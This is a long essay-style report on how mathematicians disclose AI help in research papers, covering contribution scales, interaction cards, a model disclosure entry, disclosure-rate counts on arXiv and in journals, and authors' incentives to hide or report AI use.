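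Guo wants authors to disclose what the tools did, such as searching for counterexamples or repairing a proof, without advertising a product. They could name the exact system in a separate record if there were a technical need. Liu does something similar in a "Declaration of human usage and AI usage" just before the acknowledgments, reporting that AI tools made the tables and figures, improved the wording, pointed out imprecise statements and helped find references. Liu doesn't name the tools, and thanks only people in the acknowledgments.

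The choice of product can matter a great deal for a proof, though it hardly matters for help with wording. Several runs of GPT-5 found the proof that Schmitt published, but the only run of the newer GPT-5.1 did not. Authors should name the agent as well as the model, because the same model can succeed in one system and fail in another. Feng and colleagues' agent Aletheia solved all three eigenweight problems. When they gave the same problems to Gemini Deep Think, which used the same underlying model and a similar amount of computing, it failed on all three. Liu reports that GPT-6 Astra could not find a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, a known theorem, even with expert guidance, while Pharos, an agent running on the same model, found one in 20 hours. Liu works on these agents and chose the example, but it also supports naming the agent.

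Guo's worry about advertising is still a good reason to keep product names out of titles, but a version number in a section near the references is unlikely to promote the product much.

### Scales of AI contribution

A short label could replace a long description, and several groups have proposed numbered scales. Haase and Pokutta's *Human-AI Co-Creativity* (2024) has four levels, listed here from lowest to highest. A "digital pen" gives no creative input, much like a paint program. A "task specialist" works by itself once someone has given it a problem. An "assistant" supports a process that a person drives, and the last level is a "co-creator". The task specialist works with less supervision than the assistant above it, so the levels don't measure independence.

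*The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) adapts this scale for mathematics and machine learning. Its levels run from research without AI, through "consultant", "typist" and "collaborator", to a "research associate" that can work for hours or days on a plan a person has set. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) uses a different five-level scale, based on who controls, carries out and verifies the work.

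Caparelli Piochi, in *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, assigns a form of credit to each level. Authors would cite a "tool" or mention it in the methods section, and would acknowledge an "assistant" with details of the model. A "collaborator", which contributes substantial ideas, would get a structured contribution statement. For an "autonomous discoverer", the paper would need a section on the AI's contribution and a statement naming the people who are accountable.

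Feng and colleagues use separate scales for how much the AI did and how much the result matters. They modeled the first on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. H means the core mathematics is human, C means people and AI both made essential contributions, and A means the AI produced the core essentially alone. The second runs from 0, for negligible novelty, to 4, for landmark breakthroughs. They rated the eigenweights paper A2. Separate ratings help readers outside mathematics, who might otherwise assume that a result must be important because an AI found it alone.

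The same number means something different on each scale.

| Scale | What level 2 means |
|---|---|
| *Human-AI Co-Creativity* | AI works alone on a task after receiving it |
| Zimmer and colleagues | AI writes text or code but doesn't run it |
| Caparelli Piochi | AI suggests options and a person decides |
| *AutoResearch AI* | AI carries out substantial research and people verify it |
| Feng and colleagues | The result is publishable, whoever found it |

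Readers therefore can't interpret a report of "level 2 AI use" unless the paper also names the scale. Even then, one level has to describe a whole project. Feng and colleagues would probably give Bui-Thanh's work on Hermite quadrature a C, because one of the AI systems supplied test functions that he had tried and failed to find. Zimmer and colleagues might call the same systems consultants, because Bui-Thanh asked them questions in a chat. They point out that a researcher can use several levels within one project, which is a good reason to describe the AI use behind individual results instead.

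The letters also miss some kinds of help. Feng and colleagues would give an H to a paper whose human author got the key idea while talking to a model, as long as the model made no mathematical contribution of its own. The paper would get an H even if the research might never have happened without the conversation. An author can explain this kind of help in a sentence.

### Interaction cards

Feng and colleagues also proposed a "Human-AI Interaction Card", a short table of what people asked and what the AI returned, with a link to the original prompts and outputs. The card for the eigenweights paper lists the three requests, the result of each, and the methods Aletheia used for the first.

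The cards show differences that the letters don't, such as whether the AI supplied a plan for a proof or a statement to prove. Feng and colleagues gave a C to both the paper by Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo and another by Kevin Barreto and four coauthors. Aletheia gave Lee and Seo the plan for solving their harder problem. In the other project, Aletheia first solved an Erdős problem. The mathematicians generalized it and asked for a further "meaningful, interesting generalization". Gemini Deep Think proposed one with only a rough justification, and the mathematicians proved a stronger version.

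A card can be accurate and still flattering because of what it leaves out. Lee and Seo had given the harder problem to other models and found only Aletheia's answer useful, but this appears in a footnote and not on the card. The card also says they used Gemini 3 Deep Think for the first part of their project, while Feng and colleagues write in the main text that it was Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Even a team at the company that makes Gemini mixed up its versions, so other authors should record the version on the day they use it.

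The format suits projects with a few clear exchanges. For messier projects, Feng and colleagues suggest publishing at least the prompts and outputs that contain the AI's essential new ideas.

### Standard contributor roles

Journals in many sciences already list who did what, using a standard vocabulary called CRediT (Contributor Roles Taxonomy). Its fourteen roles range from conceptualization and methodology to writing and supervision. An author could write "Validation: Claude", and people could then search databases for such entries.

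Readers would learn very little from the fourteen roles in a mathematics paper, because none of them is proving a theorem. The closest is probably "formal analysis", which is meant for analyzing a study's data. For Bui-Thanh's paper, this one role would have to cover the test functions, the redundancy proof and the formulas for the constants, so readers couldn't tell which statements the AI had proved. Guo's list of functions fits mathematics better because it includes counterexample search, proof repair and formalization.

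CRediT also describes the contributions of individual people, usually the authors. If Claude appeared in the same list, many readers would take it for an author. A journal that wants searchable records could avoid this by creating a separate field for AI systems.

Mathematicians don't traditionally say who contributed what to joint work, but a conversation with a language model leaves a transcript, so authors can often find the message in which an idea first appeared.

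### What to include

An entry should help readers find out where the ideas came from and decide how carefully to check them. That requires at least five things:

- **System and version.** The author should name the model, any agent built around it and the dates of use.
- **Task.** Proving a statement that someone has already guessed is different from finding the statement, so readers need to know what the author gave the system.
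- **Results supplied.** The entry should identify theorems, lemmas, formulas or examples by number. "Help with proofs" could mean one line or the whole argument.
- **Checking.** The author should explain how people checked each result. Working through a proof, testing a formula on known cases and running Lean give different kinds of assurance.
- **Prompts and outputs.** The entry should link to the exchanges that contain the main ideas.

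Transcripts can also help with attribution. When Aletheia solved Erdős problems that turned out to have published solutions, Feng and colleagues searched its reasoning logs to see whether it had copied them. It apparently had not, although they note that a model can still reproduce material from its training. Conversations may contain a collaborator's unpublished ideas, so it is reasonable to publish only the relevant parts.

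Bui-Thanh's two-sentence acknowledgment includes little of this, but his article as a whole does much better.

| Item | In the acknowledgment | Elsewhere in the article |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Claude and ChatGPT, no versions | Systems from late 2025, rarely saying which did what |
| Task | Not stated | Described step by step |
| Results supplied | Not stated | Identified one by one |
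| Checking | All final results verified | Described for most results |
| Prompts and outputs | None | Several quoted |

Only one of the systems got the factorials right, and readers choosing between them would have liked to know which. This may not matter for his general argument about human–AI collaboration.

### A model entry

The entry below is an illustration, based on Bui-Thanh's account. He did not write it. The brackets mark information that he hasn't given.

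> **Use of AI systems.** From mid-December 2025 to [date], the author used Claude [version] and ChatGPT [version]. The research question and the method are the author's. Giancarlo Villatoro and C. G. Krishnanunni solved the cases *n* = 2 and *n* = 3 without AI. [System] found a mistake in the draft's general formula for repeated integration by parts, but its correction left out factorials. [Other system] supplied the formula printed here. For Lemma 1, the author handled *n* = 1 and [system] constructed the test functions for the general case. The author guessed the statement of Theorem 1 (redundancy). After [system] gave two invalid proofs, the author suggested combining the new formula with the Hermite rule, and [system] produced the proof printed here. [System] derived the three explicit formulas for the constants, but its first answer for the second one was wrong. [System] also remarked,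 without being asked, that the kernel for *n* = 2 integrates to zero, and the author used this to derive the improved bound. The author worked through the proofs by hand and compared the formulas for the constants with solved cases, but did not derive the third formula independently. The author and his students reviewed the literature without AI. Claude reorganized the draft and rewrote the abstract and introduction, and the author reviewed every sentence it drafted. The exchanges behind Lemma 1, Theorem 1 and the constants are available at [link]. The author takes full responsibility for the paper.

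Bui-Thanh would need to confirm the part about checking, because his article doesn't fully explain how he checked the third constant. Having to write such a line is useful because it is harder to say you verified a particular formula when you can't remember how than to say you verified everything.

The entry takes up less than a page. Most of it should also appear in the companion paper, where readers will look for the full proofs.

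A section near the end is enough for a paper in which AI did only minor work. If an AI found the main proof, the abstract should mention it too, as Tony Feng's does. Schmitt put an author's note on the first page, explaining that AI models proved the theorem and that the result is on the borderline of being worth publishing. Schmitt warns, as do Feng and colleagues, that mathematicians now have a reason to exaggerate, because a result gets more attention when AI was involved.

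### Objections to the category

Calling the entry "AI research assistant" arguably makes software sound like a person. The word "assistant" is fairly harmless in everyday use, where people talk about "digital assistants" without believing that they are people. But in a university, a research assistant is usually a student or junior colleague who may go on to become an author. The word also fits badly when the AI supplied the strategy, as Aletheia did for Lee and Seo. "Use of AI systems" avoids both problems, and the rest of the entry can stay the same.

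A critic might also say that an acknowledgment gives too little credit to an AI that found the main proof, and this would be true if the only mention were a line at the end. Caparelli Piochi's solution is to require more prominent statements as the AI's contribution grows. People would still be the authors even if an autonomous system solved a major problem. Caparelli Piochi compares this to giving a prize to the scientists who built a telescope rather than to the telescope. But, like the example of McCune and EQP, the comparison fits the people who built the system better than those who only use it.

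Still, too little credit mainly harms readers. They could learn where the proof came from if the abstract stated it clearly or the title included one of Pantsar's labels.

An acknowledgment doesn't have to thank anyone, so an entry for AI can be matter-of-fact if thanking a machine seems silly. Bui-Thanh, for example, lists two government grants by number, without thanks, in the same section as his AI entry.

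The hardest objection to answer is that an ordinary statement about tools would serve the same purpose. Under UIN Malang's *Generative AI Policy*, which an Indonesian mathematics journal adapted from Elsevier's guidance, authors fill in a sentence with the tool's name and the "purpose of use", then state that they reviewed the content and take full responsibility for it. Bui-Thanh could have met this requirement by writing that he used Claude and ChatGPT "for developing proofs and improving the text", but readers would have learned almost nothing about the theorems.

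But he could also have put the whole model entry under "purpose of use". The useful part of his proposal is the "detailed specification of contributions", which works equally well under the Leiden Declaration's heading. A special category might still make authors more open about what the AI did. Caparelli Piochi argues that if journals forbid AI authors without offering another way to give credit, researchers have a reason to hide the AI's contributions and claim them as their own. The word "assistant" may not change this, since an author who wants credit for the AI's ideas loses it by disclosing them under any heading. Journals could get most of the benefit by keeping their existing forms and asking authors to list the statements, proofs and calculations that came from AI.

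## Whether mathematicians disclose AI use

To find out how many authors disclose AI use, De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, opened every new arXiv paper in classical analysis and representation theory from September 14 to 18, 2026. De Bie, a professor at Ghent University, chose these fields because he follows them for his research. Including papers cross-listed from other fields, the sample contained 152 papers by about 300 authors.

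| | Classical analysis | Representation theory | Both | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No statement | 42 | 43 | 85 | 55.9% |
| No AI used | 2 | 4 | 6 | 3.9% |
| AI used only for language, typesetting or figures | 4 | 4 | 8 | 5.3% |
| AI used for the mathematics | 28 | 25 | 53 | 34.9% |
| All papers | 76 | 76 | 152 | 100% |

Surprisingly few papers reported help with language alone, even though fixing English is an obvious use for a language model. Many authors probably don't think such help is worth mentioning. De Bie agrees that they often don't have to mention it, though he would like them to.

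About 35% of the papers used AI for mathematics if none of the 85 papers without a statement did, and 91% if all of them did. De Bie thinks 35% is probably too low.

For each of the 152 papers, he then wrote to the authors, asking them to add a statement even if they had used no AI. If a paper already had one, he thanked the authors and sometimes suggested improvements. He had planned to continue for a second week, but the work took too much time, and he didn't want to automate it because he enjoyed the contact with people.

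By the time De Bie published his count, he had received 33 replies, some of them AI-generated. Several authors promised to add a statement when they revised their papers, and an arXiv editor promised to look into it further. Some authors refused to name the model they had used. One said AI had found a link they had missed between their PhD thesis and another of their papers. De Bie doesn't report how many authors without a statement turned out to have used AI, which would have shown how far 35% falls short.

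One week in two fields is a small sample. Even if these papers were a random selection from a longer period, the 35% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The week may also have been unusual. De Bie's email mentions the previous week's news about the Navier–Stokes equations, which may have made some authors more willing to discuss AI.

### Larger counts

Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, collected all 32,944 papers that arXiv listed under mathematics between March 1 and August 20, 2026. They used GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, to look for statements about AI in each paper and quote the passages it relied on. They call a use "substantive" if AI helped construct a proof, formulate a problem, formalize or verify a result, or contributed to the research in a similar way. Code, literature searches and language help don't count as substantive.

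| Month (2026) | Disclosed any AI use | Disclosed substantive use | Disclosed help with a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 4.7% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| April | 5.5% | 2.2% | 1.5% |
| May | 7.8% | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| June | 9.3% | 4.1% | 3.0% |
| July | 14.9% | 7.3% | 5.2% |
| August 1–20 | 24.1% | 14.1% | 9.9% |

Disclosure thus became about five times as common in under six months, and disclosure of help with proofs became about ten times as common. Part of the increase may come from authors becoming more willing to mention AI, which the count can't distinguish from an increase in use.

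Over the whole period, Jin and colleagues found substantive use in 7.9% of classical analysis papers and 5.6% of representation theory papers, far below De Bie's 37% and 33%. The rapid growth explains much of the gap, since De Bie counted in mid-September. He also included papers from neighboring fields, and he may have counted some help with code or literature as mathematical.

The automated reading also makes mistakes. For example, the oldest entry in the team's list of open problems solved with AI is the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem, which Trygve Nagell proved in 1948. People are still checking a sample of the model's answers by hand.

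A separate count by the research group Epoch AI gives almost the same total. *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* (Abrishami, 2026) reports an increase from 4% in April, but found that only 6% of the August papers credited AI with a substantial research contribution. That is less than half of the 14% that Jin and colleagues call substantive, so the estimate depends heavily on what counts as a substantial contribution.

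### Policies and practice in other fields

Most journals with a policy on AI ask authors to disclose its use, but few published papers include a disclosure. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, found that about 70% of 5,114 leading journals, across all fields, had an AI policy, nearly always one requiring disclosure. They then searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023. Only 76, or about 0.1%, included a statement in the methods or acknowledgments that AI had helped with the writing.

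The disclosure rate was rising, and reached 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025. But the same researchers estimated from word frequencies that the share of AI-written content was about 40 times as high. The policies seem to have made little difference. AI use grew equally fast in journals with and without them. About two-thirds of the 76 papers that disclosed AI use appeared in journals with a policy, which is roughly those journals' share of the total.

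The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026), in *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?*, discusses a study that estimates that language models helped write or correct over half of recent astronomy papers. Only a tiny fraction of the papers declared this help. The post quotes the study's warning that word frequencies can't show whether a model wrote a paragraph or only corrected it, and that using them requires a guess about how authors would have written if language models didn't exist. The blogger, who edits a journal, adds that authors who do declare AI use tend to understate it.

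Surveys don't depend on detecting AI use, and they also show a large gap between use and disclosure. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Why authors aren't disclosing AI use* (2026) reports that 62% of researchers say they have used AI at some point in their work, but a review of 200 randomly chosen articles found two declarations of it.

Asking authors directly to disclose AI use can matter more than having a policy. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) found statements about AI help with the text in 1.1% of engineering articles from 2024 and 3.7% from 2025. These statements were concentrated at Elsevier, which asks authors to include a separate declaration in the manuscript, so the figures largely reflect which authors were asked directly.

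Disclosure rates are much higher at computer science conferences. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found disclosure statements in 64% of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, and in 40% of papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a language processing conference. Both conferences have disclosure policies.

Many of these statements contain little that readers want to know. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists to rate how necessary disclosure was for 21 research tasks, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always), and the average was 2.95. Respondents usually wanted to know if AI had proposed hypotheses or helped develop a theory, and rarely cared if it had formatted references or made a paper easier to read. They also wanted more disclosure when the human had supervised the AI less. Yet authors most often disclosed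 using AI to polish text and edit code.

### Why authors keep quiet

Mathematicians who use AI every day and recommend it to colleagues still hesitate to mention it in a paper, according to *The Disclosure Tax*, an essay on Washington University in St. Louis' mathematics site. They worry that readers will take "AI helped with the details" to mean "AI had the ideas". They aren't worried that readers will think the proof is wrong, since readers can check it.

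The essay describes this as a problem of incentives. An author gains almost nothing by disclosing AI use and may meet a skeptical referee. If everyone disclosed, a statement about AI would be as routine as a software citation and would carry no risk. Until then, those who disclose first risk the most, so each author waits for others to start.

A simple calculation shows how weak the pressure to disclose can be. Suppose disclosing costs an author an amount *C* in lost credit, while an author who hides AI use loses *L* if someone finds out, which happens with probability *p*. An author who cares only about credit will disclose when

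p × L > C

If one in a hundred hidden uses of AI is discovered, disclosure is in an author's self-interest only if discovery would harm them more than a hundred times as much as disclosure. Most authors also care about honesty, and the growing number of disclosure statements in mathematics suggests that many disclose without being forced to.

The probability *p* is hard to raise. Turner (2026), in *I'm Skeptical of AI Disclosures*, points out that no detector can reconstruct how an author worked. Someone can ask a model for an argument and then write every sentence themselves. This gap is serious in mathematics, where the argument is what matters, and Etingof's advice to rewrite AI output in one's own way would remove most traces of it. Turner thinks a mandate therefore makes honest authors explain themselves while dishonest ones leave the box empty. He requires disclosures from his own students,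 but set out to make the best case against requiring them.

Evidence about the cost *C* is mixed. Mohapatra and Pruthi describe an experiment by Akpinar and colleagues, who showed readers research abstracts with statements about how much a person and a language model had each contributed. Readers rated abstracts written by a person and edited by a model highest for clarity, and abstracts written entirely by a model lowest for quality and trust. But without a statement, readers speculated about where the text came from, and disclosure ended the speculation and increased trust.

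So not disclosing AI use can also hurt the author, at least where readers already suspect AI. The experiment was about abstracts, whose readers have little besides the prose to judge by. A mathematician can check a proof, so disclosure may do less damage to trust in the theorem and more to the author's share of the credit.

*When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) suggests that disclosing AI use without further detail is the riskiest form of disclosure. If authors say only that they used a model, readers may think less of them before learning how they checked its output. Authors who add that they worked through every step by hand give readers a reason to trust the work.

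Torres (2026), in *No. 031*, an issue of a newsletter on AI in science, summarizes an essay by Max Lieblich, a mathematician at the University of Washington, who argues that the word "disclose" builds shame into the norm of reporting AI use. Lieblich would treat AI like a human helper, with coauthorship for substantive contributions and an acknowledgment for assistance. This might make reporting AI use less embarrassing, but authors who hide it because they fear losing credit would have even more reason to hide it if admitting it made Claude a coauthor.

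Mathematicians sometimes also have an incentive to disclose AI use. As Schmitt and Feng's team warned, a result can attract more attention because AI was involved. Published disclosures may therefore include too many striking AI proofs and too few ordinary uses.

### Subtracting what AI can do

Disclosing AI use seems to hurt an author most under Guo's proposal to subtract from a paper's merit whatever standard AI tools can reproduce. An author who reports that ChatGPT proved Lemma 3 seems to be telling the referee not to count that proof toward the paper's merit.

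Guo replies that he would apply the same baseline to every paper, because nobody can reliably tell from the prose whether the author used AI. If referees could apply it perfectly, Lemma 3 would earn no credit whether or not the author disclosed using AI, so the author would lose nothing by being honest. Guo would also count a clear account of failed attempts, repairs and tool use slightly in the paper's favor.

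Referees can't recognize every AI-reproducible lemma, though. They would have to know what current models can prove, and their easiest evidence is the author's own statement. Suppose a referee recognizes half of these lemmas without help, and all of them when the author points them out. An author who doesn't disclose then keeps half of a lemma's value on average, so Guo's modest bonus would have to be worth more than that to make disclosure the better choice.

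A referee could instead ask a model to prove the lemma, but that takes time, and if the paper is already online, the model may find the published proof. Guo's rule is fair in principle, but it would probably still penalize disclosure.

### The case for a mandate

Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wants journals and conferences to require detailed disclosure of AI use, and he wants authors to treat disclosure as part of the research. He had long favored the idea but considered it urgent only after he helped select papers for SODA 2027, a leading conference on algorithms.

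SODA received about 50% more submissions than expected. Of the 42 papers Kretschmer had to review, at least 12 were poor and relied heavily on AI. Six were obvious, but the others took more effort to identify. One got good scores from experts who had read its polished opening pages and hadn't noticed that the later proofs had no substance. Another came from authors who admitted that they had never read it. They were testing whether an AI-written paper could get past referees, and planned to use the reviews to train their model.

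The conference already required disclosure, but Kretschmer calls its policy so vague that it was "effectively useless." He says authors who broke it rarely faced discipline, and only a few who followed it gave enough detail to help a reviewer. He takes this as an argument for a better mandate. It could equally support Turner's doubts, since people who submit papers they haven't read are unlikely to describe their AI use accurately.

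The mandate would probably be most helpful to authors who already mean to be honest, because a clear list of questions would tell them what to include. A referee who knows that a model wrote the proof in section 5 can start reading there instead of stopping after ten pages. The mandate would also give a conference firmer grounds for rejecting a paper whose authors lied. Kretschmer doesn't expect disclosure to solve the whole problem.

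### Changing what earns credit

Mandates are meant to deter authors from hiding AI use. The mathematicians who met at Harvard in October addressed the credit that authors lose by disclosing it. Harvard CMSA recommends that the field stop placing primary value on being the first to prove a result, particularly when AI tools could supply the argument with little work. If a first proof counts for less, authors lose less credit by saying that a model found it.

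The report recommends that departments explicitly recognize other work in hiring and promotion, including good questions and conjectures, formalization, shared resources and new methods of using AI in mathematics. Recognizing new methods of using AI would give some authors a direct reason to disclose their use, because they would have to describe it to get credit.

The summit would give more credit than Guo to proofs that people find themselves but AI could reproduce. It wants to value the expertise a person gains from an independent proof, even when AI-generated work overlaps with it. Under that policy, an author could benefit from truthfully stating that they used no AI. But other authors would be tempted to make the same statement falsely, and departments would have trouble telling which statements were true.

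These changes depend on hundreds of hiring committees and, according to the report, may temporarily give faculty more work. A student applying for jobs this winter can't count on them.

### Cheaper disclosure or more paperwork

Journals could improve disclosure most quickly by asking every author the same question and requiring an answer, even if the answer is "none". No author would then have to be the first to disclose, and a missing statement would no longer be ambiguous. Authors seem to respond to a direct request, judging by the Elsevier figures. Springer has told the editorial board on which De Bie serves that it will require statements with all new submissions by the end of the year.

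The form should ask about AI use in the mathematics separately from its use in language and typesetting. According to the Washington University essay, a blanket "we used AI" makes an author who only wanted help with references sound like one who got the proof from a model. Separate questions would spare the first author that suspicion and get a more useful answer from the second.

*mathAIdisclose*, a free CTAN package by Maximilian Kaipel for the typesetting system LaTeX, can save authors some of the effort of disclosure. It lets them attach AI disclosures to numbered theorems, lemmas and definitions, and prints the disclosures as footnotes or as a list at the end. The numbers stay correct when the paper changes. Authors still need to record, as they work, which results came from a model.

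Other requirements would add work without telling readers much. Requiring authors to report every grammar correction would make the important statements harder to find, and the survey of computer scientists suggests that few readers want such detail. Many of the respondents favor a sentence accepting responsibility, though 98% of the EMNLP statements and 77% of the ICLR ones lacked it. But publishers already hold authors responsible for everything in their papers, so the sentence would at most make someone read the paper more carefully before signing.

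Screening papers with AI detectors would be a misleading way to check whether mathematicians disclose AI use, because a detector might flag a paper whose author only asked Claude to improve the English of their own proof.
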